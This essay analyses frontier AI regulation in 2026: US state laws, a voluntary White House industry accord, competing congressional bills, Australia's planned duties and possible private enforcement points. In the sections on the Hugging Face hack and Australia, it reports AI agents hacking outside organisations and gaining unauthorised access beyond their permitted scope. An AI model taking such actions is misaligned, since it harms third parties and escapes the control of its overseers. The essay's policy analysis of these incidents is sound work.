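New York and Illinois followed California with their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws because all concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

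For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

### Why the Hugging Face hack changed minds

In July 2026, news broke that AI agents run by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding they did have access, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

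The victims of these attacks were outsiders. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can switch to a competitor, but Hugging Face couldn't protect itself from OpenAI's agents by choosing a different supplier. Google's users in Iran were in the same position in 2011, when a CA they had never heard of failed them. Competition does little to prevent this kind of harm, so the hack was better evidence for regulation than another offensive chatbot would have been.

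The hack also weakened the case for leaving safety to the companies. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier. Duball also describes a California class action arguing that OpenAI is responsible under the state's computer crime law even though the agents acted by themselves. If a court agrees, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents, even without a new law.

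Politicians reacted quickly. On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives presented a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Solender presents this as an unusual case of the parties working together (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The campaign group ARI (2026) published a letter in which Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and many other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits.

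Congress didn't pass anything, though. Eleven AI bills got through House committees that summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### A pledge without penalties

The White House preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Vice President JD Vance said when it released an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The one-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, was largely the work of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he thought of it after a conversation at a state dinner and sent round a draft before the White House meeting.

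President Trump signed the accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the meeting but didn't sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that the accord describes:

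1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor would assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as it planned. A management standard has the same limitation compared with a product standard.

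Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. The word "will" appears in just one promise, to meet regularly and establish standards. Martin also thinks the accord leaves the companies' incentives unchanged. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, so it has to weigh every dollar it spends on safety against spending it on a more capable product.

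In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions open.

The September text had no dates. The executive branch's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October with a 120-day time limit and told developers to report incidents. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the six companies. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

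| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get independent board members to meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

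A company faces no penalty for missing a deadline and has a lot of freedom in how it meets one, since the auditor has no date to finish by. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies committed to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each will write its own. The board committees may also have little to review, because they are due to meet by the same day the standards are due.

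The dates are still useful because, from 1 January, journalists and investors can ask each company to name its auditor, and a failure to answer would be informative. A deadline may also help with the easier steps, as it did for websites that had stayed unencrypted through inattention, but it is less likely to make a company delay a profitable model.

### Three bills in Congress

The main bipartisan proposal in the House in June 2026 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the proposal, turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as requiring audits and transparency reports.

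By December there were three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Lori Trahan, without Obernolte so far |
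| Who tests | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| How the government could stop a release | The Commerce Secretary could block it | No advanced model could come out without approval | It could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

A law that requires a regulator to approve a model before it is sold is stricter than one that only lets the regulator block it. If an understaffed regulator takes four months to examine a model, a licensing law keeps it off the market for all four months. Under a law that only allows blocking, the model might be on sale for most of that time. However, licensing also delays harmless models, and the regulator has little reason to hurry.

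A check before public release would also have come too late to prevent some of this year's incidents. Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during internal tests, before any decision about release. The SAFE draft addresses this by also requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which closely fits the Hugging Face case.

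SAFE goes further than the others on AI systems that help to build their successors. The government could require a company to limit how fast its models gain abilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Timing is SAFE's main weakness. The government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of SAFE's duties would start only after 18 months. If SAFE became law in March 2027, those duties would begin in September 2028, and a developer that releases a new version every six weeks would have released about 13 by then. Hashim and colleagues give no start dates for MONITOR or the revised FRONTIER Act.

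SAFE may take much longer than that to pass. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then. Democrats will then control Congress, but Duball reports that Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

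### Australia plans a law

An incident in Australia produced a firmer political response. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got unauthorised access to a government website for Medicare statistics. The government ordered a quick review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that developers of the most advanced models would have six legal duties, which Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, sets out:

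- keep security controls in place while developing and running a model
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit models to independent evaluation
- quickly notify the government of significant incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards change.

A new AI safety regulator would be able to impose penalties. The government expects to introduce the law in early 2027 but hasn't published a bill, set the size of the penalties or said exactly which models it would cover. It has also suggested making it a crime for an AI company to fail to prevent harm.

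Australia is a small market, so a developer could leave it instead of complying. But the duties overlap heavily with those in California and the EU, so a company that already publishes a framework and reports incidents there would save little by leaving. Several similar laws could therefore produce something close to a common standard without a treaty.

### Who could do what browsers did?

Browser makers could detect an unencrypted site, refuse to open it and leave its owner with no other way to reach most visitors. Several parties in the AI industry have some of these advantages.

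| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse | Does it compete with developers? | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Computing power | Yes, the biggest build models | Own the data centre, or split the work |
| Chip makers | Who buys chips | A sale | Nvidia and Google do | Buy from a reseller, or rent |
| App stores | The app, but not the model behind it | A place on most phones | Apple and Google do | Offer a website |
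| Model hosting sites | The model's files | Hosting | Usually not | Use another site or file sharing |
| Large buyers | Whatever the contract lets them inspect | Their business | Usually not | Sell to someone else |
| Insurers | Answers on a form, and past claims | Cover | No | Go uninsured |
| Governments | Whatever the law lets them demand | Access to their market | No, but they want their own companies to win | Develop or publish elsewhere |

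Cloud providers have attracted the most interest from researchers. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies could keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. A provider needn't read a customer's data, because the provider's billing and technical records largely show whether the customer is training a large model and how much computing power it is using.

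A large training run is hard to hide from a single provider. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a run that reaches California's threshold of 10^26 calculations would take 30,000 chips about 96 days and, at $2 an hour per chip, cost $139 million. But if the developer splits the run equally among four providers, each sees only 2.5 × 10^25, and they would need to share records to notice that the total reaches the threshold. Removing the safeguards from an existing open-weight model takes so little computing that it would look like any other small job.

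Cloud providers also lack the browser makers' independence. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, and each owns part of at least one other developer. If Amazon refused to serve Anthropic, it would lose a major customer and hurt its investment in the company, while a browser maker loses almost nothing by blocking a badly run website. Google, Meta and SpaceX have their own data centres, so no outside provider can refuse them.

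Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to expand "know your customer" checks, similar to those at banks. Providers of computing power would identify customers getting enough of it to build a frontier model, find out who ultimately controls them and watch for signs of misuse. Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released. Self-interest only partly explains its position. As a large cloud provider, it can afford the checks more easily than a small one can, but the proposal would also add to its own work and might drive away some customers.

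**Chip makers** are in a stronger position when they sell a chip. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues say AI chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that people can detect, count and withhold, and because very few companies make them. After the sale, though, the maker usually can't tell who is using a chip or for what. At congressional hearings in December, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he hadn't known about it.

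A chip maker could design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed permission. This would give the maker lasting control over the chips, much as automatic updates give a browser maker control over its browser. But attackers and foreign governments would try hard to steal the signing key, customers would hate the idea, and an owner with physical access could tamper with the chip. The maker would also need a reason to inconvenience its best customers, and Nvidia doesn't obviously have one.

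**App stores** can remove a chatbot from most phones within hours, so they could require developers to show evidence of an audit or an age check. But they don't see the model, which runs on the developer's servers and can change without an update to the app. Users could also open the chatbot in a browser, and businesses that connect their software directly to a model never use an app store. This makes the stores more useful for protecting children than for controlling dangerous research.

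**Model hosting sites** such as Hugging Face can examine the exact files they distribute, and they could refuse models without a signed test report. Most don't compete with the developers they would be refusing. But in early 2023 someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, and copies quickly spread through file sharing. When a host removes a model, casual users have more trouble finding it, but determined users may still find a copy elsewhere.

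Large buyers can write safety standards into contracts and ask for more than a regulator could get through parliament. Visa and Mastercard had similar power over online shops, which adopted HTTPS because they needed to accept cards. A group of banks that refused unaudited agents could change what developers sell to banks, but it would have little influence over a chatbot for teenagers. Buyers can also press developers to loosen safeguards. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to stop using Anthropic's models unless the company dropped its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

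**Insurers** gain when a customer avoids accidents, and they don't build competing models. But they can only price harm that somebody would have to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, an expected cost of $500 million a year. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its own expected cost is only $20 million a year, and it won't buy insurance for the rest. Insurance could therefore improve everyday safety while doing little about the worst disasters. SAFE's liability rules would make insurance more useful by settling who pays when an agent attacks a stranger.

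Governments can refuse access to a whole market, and the US government has already used some of this power. According to SiliconANGLE, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, fearing that foreign adversaries might use it for attacks, and told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. The administration also drew up a voluntary framework for companies to submit models for testing, reportedly 30 days before release. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR's licensing as effectively a formal version of this approach.

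So the American government already acts as a kind of enforcement point, but it has no published standard. A certificate authority can read Chrome's requirements and usually gets months of notice before its new certificates stop working. A developer that learns of an export control shortly before a launch can't prepare in the same way, and the public can't tell whether the decision was about safety, trade or politics.

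Governments could also forbid cloud providers from running a frontier model unless an approved assessor had tested it and signed a statement about that exact version. The provider would then only have to verify a signature, as a browser does, and wouldn't have to judge a competitor's safety. It would therefore matter less that Google competes with the developers it hosts. But the scheme would work only if the law also covered companies that run models in their own data centres, and if the assessors were good.

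### Objections to a mandate

Some critics say that strict rules in America or Europe would only help developers elsewhere. A law can bind foreign companies that sell in its territory, as the EU's does, but not a foreign laboratory that publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download. Supporters can reply that delaying the spread of a new ability is still useful. Microsoft suggests using the period between a breakthrough and its wider spread to fix vulnerable software and strengthen critical infrastructure, so that the ability does less damage once everyone has it.

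The delay needn't set the leading developers back much. If they are six months ahead and every release waits 30 days for testing, their lead falls to five months and stays there, because the delays don't accumulate. They would lose more of their lead if testing also slowed their research, or if each test found problems that took months to fix. The reply also depends on governments using the time well. If nobody repairs the vulnerable systems, a mandate on closed models postpones the harm without reducing it.

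Another worry is that rules written for today's largest companies will protect them from new competitors. To avoid this, California reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, but that also exempts a small company with a very dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power avoids that problem at first. However, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The government would have to lower the threshold to keep covering such models, and the rules would gradually reach smaller companies.

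Public testing would help small companies more. If government evaluators test the models, as under SAFE, a small company doesn't have to hire an expensive auditor, though it still has to fix any problems they find. That makes SAFE fairer to newcomers than the two bills that rely on private verification organisations, unless the government pays those organisations too.

The objection with the most support from the history of web encryption is that a law may lock in a weak standard. Export-grade ciphers still caused security holes long after the US government stopped requiring them. Singer and colleagues describe the choice for AI as a dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm.

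A weak law can also block a stronger one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation. That fear is reasonable, because Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after passing a major law on it. Hashim also argued that the bill might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

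The sponsors of SAFE answer that their bill is "a floor – not a ceiling", which leaves states free to demand more. That limits the damage if the federal standard proves too weak, but makes a single shared standard less likely. A developer can satisfy several states at once if they differ only in how quickly incidents must be reported, but not if they require incompatible tests or report formats. Congress could set a single national format for the evidence and let states require better results.

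A law can also leave the technical details to a regulator that can replace them quickly. TLS has lasted partly because browsers and servers can drop a broken cipher without redesigning the protocol. Congress could require the regulator to review each test every year and withdraw any that developers have learned to pass without making their models safer. The regulator would need its own experts to recognise such tests, and it would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire them.
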